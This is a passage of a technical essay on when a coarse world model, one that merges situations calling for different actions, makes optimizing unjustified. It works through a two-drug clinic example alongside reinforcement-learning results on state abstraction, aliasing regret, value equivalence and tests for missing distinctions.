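# When an agent's world model is too coarse to justify optimizing

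## Choosing the best action with a model that merges different situations

An agent that plans ahead relies on a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. It takes the action with the best predicted result. No world model includes every detail of the world, so each one represents many different situations as the same. This is usually harmless. But sometimes the merged situations call for different actions, and then the top-ranked action can be a poor choice even though the model's predictions are correct on average.

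Suppose a clinic has two drugs for one disease, and a quarter of its patients carry a certain gene. Drug A cures 90% of non-carriers but only 20% of carriers, while drug B cures 60% of both groups. An agent picks the drug for each patient, and its world model has no variable for the gene.

| | Share of patients | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-carriers | 75% | 90% | 60% |
| Carriers | 25% | 20% | 60% |
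| All patients, as the model has them | 100% | 72.5% | 60% |

The model ranks A above B, so the agent gives everyone A. The model predicts that 72.5% of patients will recover, and over thousands of patients 72.5% do, so the agent would find no error by comparing its forecasts with its results. But a doctor who knew which patients carried the gene would give A to non-carriers and B to carriers, and would cure 82.5%. The whole loss of ten cures per hundred patients falls on the 25 carriers, of whom A cures 5 and B would cure 15.

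### The vocabulary, applied to the clinic

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. "A for everyone" is one policy, and the doctor's is another. The reward is a number the agent receives after acting, here 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise.

Agents usually have to consider more than the next reward. Whitehead and Ballard (1991) define the return in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* as the sum of future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the clinic treats one patient a week and the discount factor is 0.9. A cure today counts as 1, a cure next week as 0.9, a cure the week after as 0.81, and so on. A policy that cures a share *p* of patients then has an expected return of *p*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*p*, which is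 7.25 for "A for everyone" and 8.25 for the doctor.

A Q-value is the expected return of taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose that policy is to give everyone A, which is worth 0.9 × 7.25 = 6.525 from next week on. If today's patient is a carrier, A has a Q-value of 0.2 + 6.525 = 6.725 and B has 7.125, so B is better. If today's patient is a non-carrier, A has 7.425 and B again has 7.125, so A is better. The agent's model doesn't distinguish carriers from non-carriers, so it assigns A a value of 7.25 and B a value of 7.125 for every patient.

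A ground state is a state of the world in full detail, which in the clinic means a patient together with the gene. A state abstraction assigns each ground state to one of a smaller number of groups, called cells. The agent's model puts carriers and non-carriers into a single cell. It is therefore coarser than a model that includes the gene, because it merges patients whom that model separates and separates none whom that model merges. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the policies open to such an agent as those that behave identically on all ground states in a cell. The clinic's agent can give everyone in the cell A, give everyone B, or toss a coin, but it cannot choose treatment by gene as the doctor does.

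The restriction does not show up in the forecast because each number in a cell is an average. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) defines the reward of a merged state as a weighted average of the rewards of its ground states. Weights of 75% and 25% give the 72.5% in the table. These weights depend on the clinic's mix of patients and not on the drug, so the forecast would change if the share of carriers changed.

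Regret is the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, measures it over a fixed number of steps. Over a hundred patients, the agent's expected regret is 82.5 − 72.5 = 10 cures. The agent has no regret compared with the best policy that ignores the gene, because "A for everyone" is that policy. The ten lost cures are aliasing regret, the expected loss from having to act the same way throughout each cell. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, gives a formula that adds up this loss cell by cell, and calls a representation adequate when the total is zero.

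The last term, misspecification, describes a set of candidate models that does not contain the process that produces the data. Whether an omitted variable amounts to misspecification depends on what one counts as the data. Suppose the clinic's agent considers every model with one cure rate per drug, and its records hold a single visit per patient, with the drug and the outcome. One candidate, with rates of 72.5% and 60%, fits those records perfectly, but no candidate fits once somebody adds the gene to the records. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) raises the same issue when it asks whether the choice of features is part of the choice of candidate models, and calls the question difficult. The clinic's agent can therefore check its models against its records, find no misfit, and still lose ten patients in a hundred.

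### Coarse, noisy, or simply wrong

Other faults can look much like this one to the agent. In a second clinic, say, no gene matters and A has a 72.5% chance of curing any patient. The agent's model makes the same forecasts there, and its records look the same. But the outcomes in this clinic are just noisy. No policy beats "A for everyone", so the model is as fine as it needs to be.

Now suppose the agent in this second clinic has tried A on only 20 patients, of whom 11 recovered. It estimates a cure rate of 55% and ranks B first. The model's numbers are wrong, but more patients will correct them. The estimate is typically off by about ten percentage points after 20 patients and one point after 2,000. In the original clinic, more patients would also bring the estimate closer to 72.5%, but the agent would still lose ten cures per hundred patients.

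*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the standard terms for this. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, either because the learner has too little data to find its best candidate model or because the best candidate itself differs from the truth. The uncertainty in a coarse model is hard to classify in this scheme. In the paper's example, two classes of objects overlap when plotted along one feature, so a learner with only that feature must treat the overlap as chance. When a second feature is added, the classes separate cleanly. The paper concludes that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, since the same uncertainty can count as chance or ignorance depending on how the objects are described.

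The clinic partly shows this effect, since knowing the gene removes almost half of the variance in the outcomes of A (from 0.199 to 0.108) but none of the variance in the outcomes of B. This fits a rule of thumb from *JUCAL* (2026) that more samples reduce ignorance and more measured features reduce apparent noise. However, an agent can't reliably find its coarse cells by looking for the noisy ones. The second clinic's cell is just as noisy but has no hidden differences, and a confident forecast can also be coarse. *JUCAL* describes a property whose recorded features make a sale look almost impossible, until the address turns out to be a Park Avenue penthouse and the chance moves toward one half.

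The usual way of diagnosing an agent's failures doesn't help much either. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates the world model, which describes, from the planner, which chooses, so that engineers can tell whether a failure comes from wrong dynamics, a wrong objective, or a poor search. The clinic's agent fails because its model merges different situations, even though its forecasts are right on average, its objective is right, and it can hardly go wrong in searching over two drugs.

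### Where the missing distinction is

What any test can achieve depends on whether the gene affects what the agent receives. Three quite different cases are possible with the same gene and drugs.

*The raw data contain the distinction that the model drops.* Every patient arrives with a laboratory report that lists the gene, but the model uses only the diagnosis. The agent can sort its old records by gene and find cure rates of 90% and 20% instead of a single rate of 72.5%. When a report has hundreds of fields, though, it is hard to know which one to sort by.

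*Only history reveals the distinction.* No single observation shows the gene, but a sequence of observations can provide evidence of it, as when a patient returns uncured after a course of A. Whitehead and Ballard called it perceptual aliasing when one internal state represents several states of the world, and found that it can badly disrupt learning. In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum built a simulated driver that could look along only one lane at a time, in one direction. In some situations, it had to remember up to three earlier steps to drive well. He described the driver's learning algorithm as handling both "too much sensory data" and "too little sensory data", which correspond closely to the dropped field and the missing history.

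*No sensor records the distinction.* The clinic never tests for the gene and sees each patient only once. Its records are therefore statistically identical to those of the second clinic, where the gene does not matter, and records from a million more patients would not distinguish the two. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a similar result. In its example, a hidden bit determines the label at one location, but all the training data come from another, where labels are fair coin flips whatever the bit is. No amount of data from the second location reduces the uncertainty about the first, but a single observation at the first removes it. The clinic would need more than one gene test, because each patient has their own gene, whereas the hidden bit is one fact about the whole problem. In both cases, though, the agent needs a different kind of data, because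 more of the same kind does not help.

All of this assumes that the agent learns who recovered. Huang mostly studies agents whose records include observations and actions but not the losses that followed. A clinic with such records could be unable to learn from them that the gene matters, even if they included the gene for every patient.

### What "justified in optimizing" means

An agent is justified in optimizing with a model when the action that the model ranks best is also good enough in the world, by the agent's own objective. Accurate forecasts are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If drug A in the clinic example cured 70% of carriers instead of 20%, the model would still merge the two kinds of patient, and its forecast of 85% would be wrong for each kind. But A would be the better drug for both, so merging them would not lead to a worse choice.

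"Good enough" requires a benchmark and a tolerance for falling short of it. The tolerance depends on the stakes. Losing ten cures per hundred patients may be acceptable for a mild rash but not for a fatal infection. The natural benchmark is the best policy that distinguishes the ground states, which in the clinic is the doctor's policy, even though the clinic can't follow it without a gene test. The best policy available within the existing cells would be useless as a benchmark because every coarse model with accurate averages meets it, including the clinic's. Comparing the clinic's results with the doctor's also shows that a perfect gene test would allow ten more cures per hundred patients.

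Every agent's model has to merge some situations. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that an agent inside its environment must be smaller than that environment and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Its set of candidate models is therefore always misspecified, in that none of them matches the world in full detail. More computing power does not remove this limit. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, model the agent as a computation that runs inside its environment, and prove that such an agent faces a partly hidden world with infinitely many states, whatever its capacity. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes the limit in its definition of a world model as a compression of the world's state transitions under finite computational resources.

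Even an agent with unlimited memory would have good reason to merge states, because most differences between them are irrelevant to its goal. *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving* (2026) gives the example of the concept "book", which covers a huge set of states of the universe that differ in details such as the exact position of Mars. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) requires a world model to predict only how the task-relevant aspects of the environment may change. Abel gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with the exit at the far end. An agent loses nothing by ignoring its sideways position and tracking only its progress along the hall. In a hallway 10 squares wide and 50 long, this reduces 500 states to 50.

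Merging also speeds up learning, since each cell then covers more experience. A clinic that sorted its patients by forty yes-or-no features would have over a trillion cells, far more than there are people, and could never estimate a cure rate for most cells. McCallum's driver faced more than 21,000 states of the world but learned to drive using 143 internal states, and it drove better than a policy an expert had spent two hours writing by hand. The clinic's model fails because it merges patients who need different drugs, not simply because it is coarse. The agent has to detect that these patients differ without already having the finer model.

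There are four main views on how an agent should handle a model that may be too coarse to justify optimizing. The agent could judge the model by how much merging states reduces performance on the objective, test the model's predictions, watch for unfamiliar inputs, or limit its optimization whatever the tests show. The views differ on whether an agent can learn from its own experience that its model merges states that differ, whether a tested model stays adequate once the agent optimizes, and what the objective means when one state turns out to be several.

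## The view that merging states is harmless if the objective loses nothing

The number of things a world model gets wrong does not determine how much return an agent loses by planning with it. In Abel's hallway, the agent loses nothing by using a model that cannot predict which square it will stand on next. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a world model, written as program code, that matched its environment to within a billionth everywhere it was tested but left out one rare mode of the environment's behavior that the test did not cover. Planning with this model captured almost none of the available return.

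On the first of the four views, an agent should therefore judge its model by how much merging states worsens its performance on the objective, not by the model's accuracy. If the aliasing regret is zero, merging does no harm, however much detail it discards.

### The loss in each cell

Take a single decision first. Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of a ground state *s*, and let ℓ(*s*, *a*) be the expected loss from taking action *a* there. Huang gives each cell's share of the aliasing regret as

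minₐ Σₛ *p*(*s*) ℓ(*s*, *a*) − Σₛ *p*(*s*) minₐ ℓ(*s*, *a*),

where both sums cover the states in the cell. The left-hand term is the loss from the best single action for the whole cell. The right-hand term is the loss if each state had its own best action. Adding up the differences over all cells gives the aliasing regret.

In the clinic, let the loss be 1 for a patient who stays ill and 0 for a patient who is cured. The average loss is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275 if everyone gets A and 0.4 if everyone gets B, so A is the better single treatment. Giving A to non-carriers and B to carriers reduces the average loss to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.175. The difference of 0.10 is the ten lost cures per hundred patients.

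A cell has an action conflict when no single action is best for all of its states that can occur. The aliasing regret is zero exactly when no cell has an action conflict. In each state, the cell's best single action loses at least as much as that state's own best action, so no cell can contribute a negative amount to the regret. The total is therefore zero only if every cell contributes zero. A cell contributes zero only if the shared action does as well as the state's own best action in every state that can occur, which makes it a best action for all of them. Conversely, if some action is best in all of those states, using it throughout the cell adds no loss.

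Whether the condition holds depends on the clinic's patients as well as its drugs. With no carriers, the same model would be adequate. If 5% of patients were carriers, merging would lose two cures per hundred patients. The loss peaks at about 17 per hundred when 43% are carriers. Beyond that point, B becomes the better drug for the whole cell, and the loss falls to three per hundred when 90% are carriers.

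### When one decision leads to another

In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what follows it, and the agent's model has to predict that from merged states too. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of what happened earlier. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman sorted the existing ways of merging states in such a process into five types. Abel restates their definitions, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes what each type guarantees. The last column of the table concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates Q-values from experience, without a world model.

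| What merged states must share | Is the merged model's best policy also best in the world? | Does Q-learning reach a best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the chance of reaching each cell | Yes | Yes |
| The Q-values of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The optimal Q-values of every action | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may never settle |
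| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

Any abstraction that satisfies the condition in one row also satisfies those in the rows below it, so the lower rows allow more merging. The strictest condition is usually called bisimulation. Under the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), which goes back to Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), two states are bisimilar when every action gives them the same immediate reward and the same probabilities of landing in each group of bisimilar states. The ten squares in one row of Abel's hallway qualify, because a step forward from any of them leads to the next row. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest such model, which an agent can then use to solve the original problem.

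Bisimulation keeps much that an agent doesn't need. Walsh and colleagues show this in a grid world where each state consists of a position, a color and a counter. One action changes the color, with a penalty that depends on the current color, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. A good agent never uses either action. An abstraction that preserves all the optimal Q-values can drop the counter but must keep the color, because the color affects the penalty for an action the agent will never take. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can drop both, which reduces 10,000 states per position to one when there are a hundred colors and a hundred counter values.

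The abstraction that preserves only the best action goes further and drops one of the two position coordinates, and planning then fails. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give a smaller example of the same failure, in which the agent makes two choices in a row:

| First choice | Immediate reward | Reward from the best second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
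| Solid arrow | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dashed arrow | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The two arrows lead to different states, but the same second choice is best in both, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action may merge the two states. The merged cell then has a single value *v*, between 1 and 3. The model assigns 0 + *v* to the solid arrow and 1 + *v* to the dashed arrow, so it ranks the dashed arrow first whatever *v* is, and the agent collects 2 instead of 3.

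This example has no aliasing regret, because the policy that takes the solid arrow and then the shared best action treats the merged states alike and still earns 3. So an abstraction can be adequate even when optimizing with the merged model is unjustified. In a task with several steps, adequacy guarantees that some best policy treats merged states alike, but not that the model will rank that policy first. Planning also requires merged states to have the same or nearly the same value. An agent could avoid the problem here by trying all four policies in the world, where the best one would earn 3. Walsh and colleagues note that methods of this kind may still work when planning doesn't.

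### States that are nearly alike

Few states in a realistic problem have exactly equal values. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman therefore consider merging states that are only similar. If the optimal Q-values of merged states differ by at most ε for every action, the best policy in the merged model falls short of the true optimal policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor.

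The proof has three parts. First, merging introduces an error of up to ε at each time step, and the discounted errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ) in any Q-value. Second, the model's Q-value may be too high for one action and too low for another by that much, so the action with the highest Q-value in the model can be worse than the best one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Third, the agent may make such a mistake at every time step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

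For agents that plan far ahead, the guarantee is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a discounted return above 100. The bound on the loss is 20,000ε, so once ε reaches 0.005, the bound is at least 100 and rules out no possible loss. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require the merged states' Q-values to agree to within 0.00005.

The same paper gives an even weaker bound, based on the accuracy of the model, for merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε. This bound grows with the number of states, and for a thousand states and γ = 0.99 it is uninformative once ε reaches about 0.00000005. The two versions of ε measure different quantities, so the comparison is loose, but it favors judging similarity by value where the agent can.

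Both bounds describe the worst case, and the actual loss may be far smaller. In the variant of the clinic where A cures 70% of carriers, A is the better drug for everyone, so merging carriers with non-carriers loses nothing. But with γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values of A differ by 0.2 between the two groups, so the bound on the loss is 40, even though no policy could earn more than 10. The bound depends only on how far apart the values are, not on whether the best action differs between the states.

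Merging can also make a cell's behavior depend on its history. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example in which two actions lead from a starting state to two different states, which the abstraction then merges into one cell. The same next move leads to different places from these two states, so the agent cannot predict where it will go from the cell without remembering its previous action. This is a serious fault if the aim is prediction, but it need not harm the objective. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that an agent can still have a guarantee of near-optimal performance when the merged process is not Markov, meaning that the current cell and action do not predict what follows as well as the full history would.

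### Learning only what planning needs

The same idea can guide how an agent learns its model. A planner typically starts with a guess *v* at the value of each state and improves it with Bellman updates. Each update replaces the value of a state with the expected reward there plus γ times the guessed value of the next state. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy in a chosen set and every guess in another chosen set.

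A value-equivalent model can be wrong about where actions lead. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give the example of a maze with a single goal, where a square's value depends only on its distance from the goal. If a step leads to one square and the model predicts another at the same distance, the update is still correct. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that matching values is a looser requirement than bisimulation, because two states can have equal values when a difference in their immediate rewards cancels a difference in their futures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as misspecified in a way that fits the task, since its values are right even where its observations are wrong.

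The case for learning this way is strongest when the agent's model has little capacity. The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the model that makes the recorded transitions most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that it can fail to find a model with exactly the right updates even when one is available, because it uses capacity on transitions that don't affect planning. They compared the two methods on a grid of four rooms, a ball-catching game and balancing a pole on a cart, using data from an agent that acted at random. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, most clearly when the models were small. Some runs used true value functions for training, which a real agent would not have, but random functions that the agent could represent also worked well.

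However, the designer has to choose the policies and guesses. As the sets grow, fewer models fit, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by requiring only that the model give the right value for each policy. Many models can then pass even when the set includes every policy, and planning with any of them yields a policy that is optimal in the world. These models can omit the background of an image, for example. The guarantee holds if the set includes every policy that never randomizes, but it can fail if even one of these is missing, because that policy may be the only optimal one. An agent that doesn't yet know the optimal policy can't tell which policies are safe to leave out.

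This work also helps explain MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans with a learned model. The 2021 paper shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimizes an upper bound on the error in these values, and a modification based on this finding brought a small but significant improvement on Atari games. However, in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues prove that the losses normally used to train models to predict values, including MuZero's, do not always recover the correct model and value function. They propose corrections, and find that models that represent chance have an advantage even where deterministic models can predict values accurately.

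Research from late 2026 relaxes the demands on the model further. *VPFlow* (2026), a method for reaching goals using previously recorded data, treats two predicted states as equivalent if its value function rates them equally for the current goal. This allows more freedom in learning the model, but any error in the value function also affects which states count as equivalent. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) considers agents built on large language models and judges an abstraction by how well a fixed agent performs with it, without needing the environment's transition probabilities. This is easier to measure than aliasing regret, but it only tests whether the abstraction is adequate for that agent. An agent that ignores the gene does equally well without it, so an abstraction that omits the gene could pass even though it would cause a better agent to cure fewer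 patients.

### A model that suits one objective can fail the next

An abstraction that loses nothing for one objective may lose a great deal for another. In the variant of the clinic where A cures 70% of carriers, a model without the gene is adequate for maximizing cures. Suppose that A also causes lasting harm to 20% of carriers and to nobody else, and that the clinic counts each harm as one lost cure. A is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for a carrier, less than B's 0.6. The patients and drugs are the same, but the cell now has an action conflict, which loses the equivalent of 2.5 cures per hundred patients.

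A representation must preserve far more to be safe for every objective than to be safe for one. Huang contrasts adequacy with a standard that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the 1950s, which requires a summary of the data to preserve the best attainable result for every possible loss and every population. Adequacy requires this for only one loss and one population, so an adequate model can be much smaller, but it may fail when the loss or the population changes.

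Letcher and colleagues show how a variety of goals restores the missing detail. They ask when the Q-values an agent learns for many goals fit only one set of transition probabilities. In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough if every state has a different value, unlike the equidistant squares in the maze. In a finite world with chance, their proof requires at least as many goals as states. In experiments on a grid of four rooms, they recovered a nearly perfect model with one goal when moves were certain, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In a simulated robot arm, four goals about position yielded a model good enough to plan for goals about speed.

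So the more varied an agent's goals are, the more accurately its model must represent the world to get the values right. For a general-purpose agent, judging a model by the objective may be close to judging it by accuracy. But these results assume that the agent observes the full state, and a clinic that never records the gene would not discover it by pursuing more goals.

An agent that expects new tasks can keep some distinctions that its current task doesn't need. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of related tasks first and keeping every feature that mattered in at least one of them. Their guarantee assumes a large sample. If the sample is small or the next task is unusual, the features the agent kept may not be enough.

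### Checking the definition requires the detailed model

Even for a fixed objective, an agent can't generally calculate its own aliasing regret. The clinic's agent can use its records to estimate the loss from its best single action, 0.275. To find the loss if it treated each patient correctly, 0.175, it needs the cure rates for carriers and non-carriers, which its model leaves out. The problem is worse in longer tasks because three of the five types of abstraction depend on optimal values or optimal actions. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman note that finding such an abstraction often requires solving the original problem first, which defeats the purpose of the abstraction.

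Value equivalence does not remove this difficulty, because it takes the agent's states as given. Grimm and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how an agent should construct its states from observations. If the clinic's agent has just one state, "a patient", the correct update for drug A is 0.725 plus γ times the value of the next patient, which is exactly what its model gives. The model therefore passes the value-equivalence test, which would detect the fault only if it treated carriers and non-carriers as separate states.

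Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard even when the full model is known, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They also give an efficient algorithm for the much easier problem of checking whether two given models are exactly equivalent.

Methods based on this view mostly start with a detailed model and look for details to drop. Jong and Stone tested theirs on a simulated taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination, a task with 500 states. Their program learned the full task 25 times, at about 75,000 steps each, and then correctly found that the destination doesn't matter until the passenger is in the taxi. Knowing this can save effort on later tasks of the same kind. But an agent whose model is too coarse has the reverse problem, because it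 has to find a distinction that its model lacks, using only the rewards it receives and the history it can remember.

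## Tests for missing distinctions that use rewards and history

With one visit per patient, the clinic's mixture of two cure rates looks exactly like a single rate of 72.5%. Repeat visits are more informative because each patient's gene stays the same from one visit to the next.

Suppose each patient falls ill twice and takes drug A both times, and that among patients of the same type, the second outcome is independent of the first. Non-carriers then recover both times with probability 0.81 and carriers with probability 0.04, so 61.75% of all patients recover twice. Since 72.5% recover the first time, the chance that a patient who recovered once will recover again is 61.75/72.5, or about 85%.

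| First course of A | Share of patients | Carriers among them | Cured by a second course of A | Coarse model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 72.5% | 7% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Not cured | 27.5% | 73% | 39% | 72.5% |

In the second clinic, where outcomes are merely noisy, both groups would recover at 72.5%. Repeat visits therefore distinguish a coarse model from noisy outcomes. About 45 patients would usually be enough, since the gap in recovery rates would then be about three times its standard error. If only 5% of patients were carriers, the two rates would be 89% and 69%, and equally strong evidence would require about 380 patients. Two courses of drug B would not reveal the missing distinction, because B cures 60% of both types.

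The agent can use this history without learning that a gene exists. Among patients for whom A has failed once, B cures 60% and A cures 39%. If the agent repeats A when it worked and switches to B when it didn't, it cures 78.25% of patients at the second visit. That recovers more than half of the ten cures per hundred patients that the coarse model loses at that visit.

### Splitting a state when its past predicts the return

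Researchers first tried to find missing distinctions by predicting observations. Chrisman's 1992 method learned a hidden Markov model, in which unobserved states produce what the agent sees, and added states when they improved its predictions of the next observation. According to *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models* (Wierstra and Wiering, 2004), this method could not separate places that look the same but differ in reward. Chrisman conjectured that splitting states by their utility, meaning the return that follows them, would be impossible.

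McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, refuted the conjecture with an algorithm that splits a state only when the split helps the agent predict utility. The number of states therefore depends on the difficulty of the task, not on how much the agent can perceive.

The algorithm can't simply split the states with the most variable returns, because some of that variation is chance. Instead, it compares the returns from one state according to where the agent came from. If the state is Markov, the agent's previous location should make no difference to the return. McCallum, in *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, describes the steps:

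1. The agent starts with one internal state for each distinct observation.
2. It acts for a fixed number of steps and records its actions, observations and rewards.
3. It re-estimates its model's transition probabilities, along with the probability that it was in each internal state at each step.
4. It works backward through the rewards to find the return that actually followed each step. It doesn't use its own value estimates here, because the estimate for a merged state may be a meaningless average.
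5. For each state and action, it sorts these returns by the previous state and calculates a confidence interval for the mean of each group.
6. If some intervals don't overlap, it divides them into clusters of overlapping intervals, makes one copy of the state for each cluster, and returns to step 2.

In the clinic, the state the agent might split is the consultation, which can follow either a cure or a failure. If 100 patients each took A twice, the 95% intervals for the second course's cure rate would typically run from about 77% to 93% after a cure and from 20% to 58% after a failure. These intervals don't overlap, so the agent would split the state.

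This procedure separates states that differ in value even when the same action is best in both. A planner sometimes needs that distinction, as Jong and Stone's two arrows showed in the previous section. McCallum gives a maze with the same problem. He suspects that separating states by both best action and value is necessary and sufficient for learning the best policy, but he has no proof.

The algorithm looks back only one step at a time. It can build longer memories by splitting repeatedly, but only if each split improves its predictions on its own. According to Wierstra and Wiering, this prevents it from solving some tasks that require longer memories. It is also slow. McCallum acknowledges in a follow-up paper, *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, that this algorithm and Chrisman's both need a very large number of training steps.

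McCallum's later algorithms store all experiences and sort them with a tree. *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) presents the first, Utile Suffix Memory. Its successor, U-Tree, learned the driving task described in the first section. Each branching point in U-Tree specifies a feature and how many steps back to look for it. In the clinic, one branching point could check the gene in today's laboratory report, and another the outcome of the previous visit. The same tree can therefore restore both dropped fields and missing history.

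The leaves of the tree are the agent's internal states. Below each leaf, U-Tree grows a fringe of provisional branches and distributes the leaf's experiences among them. It then compares the returns in these branches using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is sensitive to any difference between two distributions, not only in their averages. If the returns appear to come from different distributions, the provisional branches become leaves, and U-Tree grows a new fringe below them. With a fringe several levels deep, U-Tree can find features that matter only in combination. In the driving task, McCallum counts more than 2,500 possible observations, so an agent that always remembered the last three would need over 15 billion states, compared with U-Tree's 143.

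Wierstra and Wiering provide some evidence that this works because of the returns. Their algorithm fits a hidden Markov model to observations and returns together, with an adjustable weight on the returns. They tested it in a small maze where the agent sees only the walls next to it. With a weight of zero, most runs had not learned a good route after 100 trials. Every run succeeded with a weight of 0.4, and learning was even faster with 0.2. Utile Suffix Memory needed about a quarter as many trials in this maze, but Wierstra and Wiering consider their method better suited to very noisy tasks.

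All these algorithms risk splitting states by accident. If a laboratory report has 300 irrelevant fields and the agent tests each at the 5% level, about 15 will appear to matter. Every unnecessary split leaves fewer patients in each cell. A stricter test would make fewer such mistakes but take longer to find the gene.

### When a finer model is worth the data it needs

Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test that takes this cost into account. The designer supplies a fixed set of data and two abstractions, one finer than the other. The algorithm builds a model with the coarse abstraction and solves it for the optimal Q-values. It then applies one Bellman update to these Q-values, using the rewards and transitions recorded in the finer cells. If the finer distinctions don't affect the values, the update should change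 nothing except through sampling error. The largest change in any Q-value is called the Bellman residual. The algorithm switches to the finer abstraction if the residual is at least 2*E*, where *E* is a bound on the estimation error:

*E* = *R*/(1 − γ) × √(ln(6*km*/δ) / 2*n*).

Here *R* is the largest possible reward, γ is the discount factor, *k* is the number of finer cells and *m* is the number of actions. The data contain at least *n* records for every combination of finer cell and action. δ is the chance of error that the designer accepts.

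If we treat the clinic as a series of separate decisions, γ = 0. The coarse model gives A a Q-value of 0.725, but carriers recover only 20% of the time on A, so the residual is 0.525. With δ = 0.05, the threshold 2*E* falls to this level once there are about 45 patients for each combination of gene and drug. If half of each type gets each drug, carriers on A make up an eighth of all patients, so the algorithm switches after about 360 patients.

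Until then, it keeps the coarse model. A finer model has less error from merging but has less data in each cell. Suppose the clinic has records of 480 patients, half on each drug, and splits them by month of birth, which has no effect on either drug. Each month has 20 patients per drug. The agent would pick the worse drug for about one month in five, and would cure two or three fewer patients per hundred than if it had pooled the months. Splitting on a useful distinction can also lead to worse decisions if its effect is small. Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, reports that coarser models can improve performance in simulated tasks even when they discard some relevant information, partly because they pool samples that a finer model keeps apart.

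Jiang and colleagues prove that, even if neither abstraction is perfect, their algorithm's guarantee is nearly as good as that of the better one, up to a factor that grows with the planning horizon. But the guarantee rests on worst-case bounds, which are very cautious for the clinic. With records of 40 patients, half on each drug, an agent that split them by gene would on average lose only one or two cures per hundred compared with the doctor. The coarse model loses at least ten, yet the algorithm would keep it until it had records of about 360 patients. With γ = 0.9, the residual would still be 0.525 but *E* would be ten times as large, so the algorithm would need a hundred times as many patients to switch, about 36,000.

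The algorithm may also split a cell that has no action conflict. In the variant where A cures 70% of carriers, A is the better drug for everyone. But the residual is 0.15, and the algorithm would switch after about 4,400 patients. The extra cell does little harm with that much data.

### Why coarse data can mislead a test

The error bound above assumes that the records are independent samples. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that this assumption can fail when an agent gathers its own data and sees only cells. In the paper's example, a cell X contains two states, and the agent always leaves X for cell Y or cell Z. It goes to Y with probability 0.6 from the first state and 0.4 from the second. It later returns from Y to the first state and from Z to the second.

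Suppose the agent starts in the first state. Its chance of going to Y is 0.6 the first time it leaves X, and 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 the second time. If the two departures were independent, it would go to Y both times with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because the first trip to Y brings the agent back to the state from which Y is more likely.

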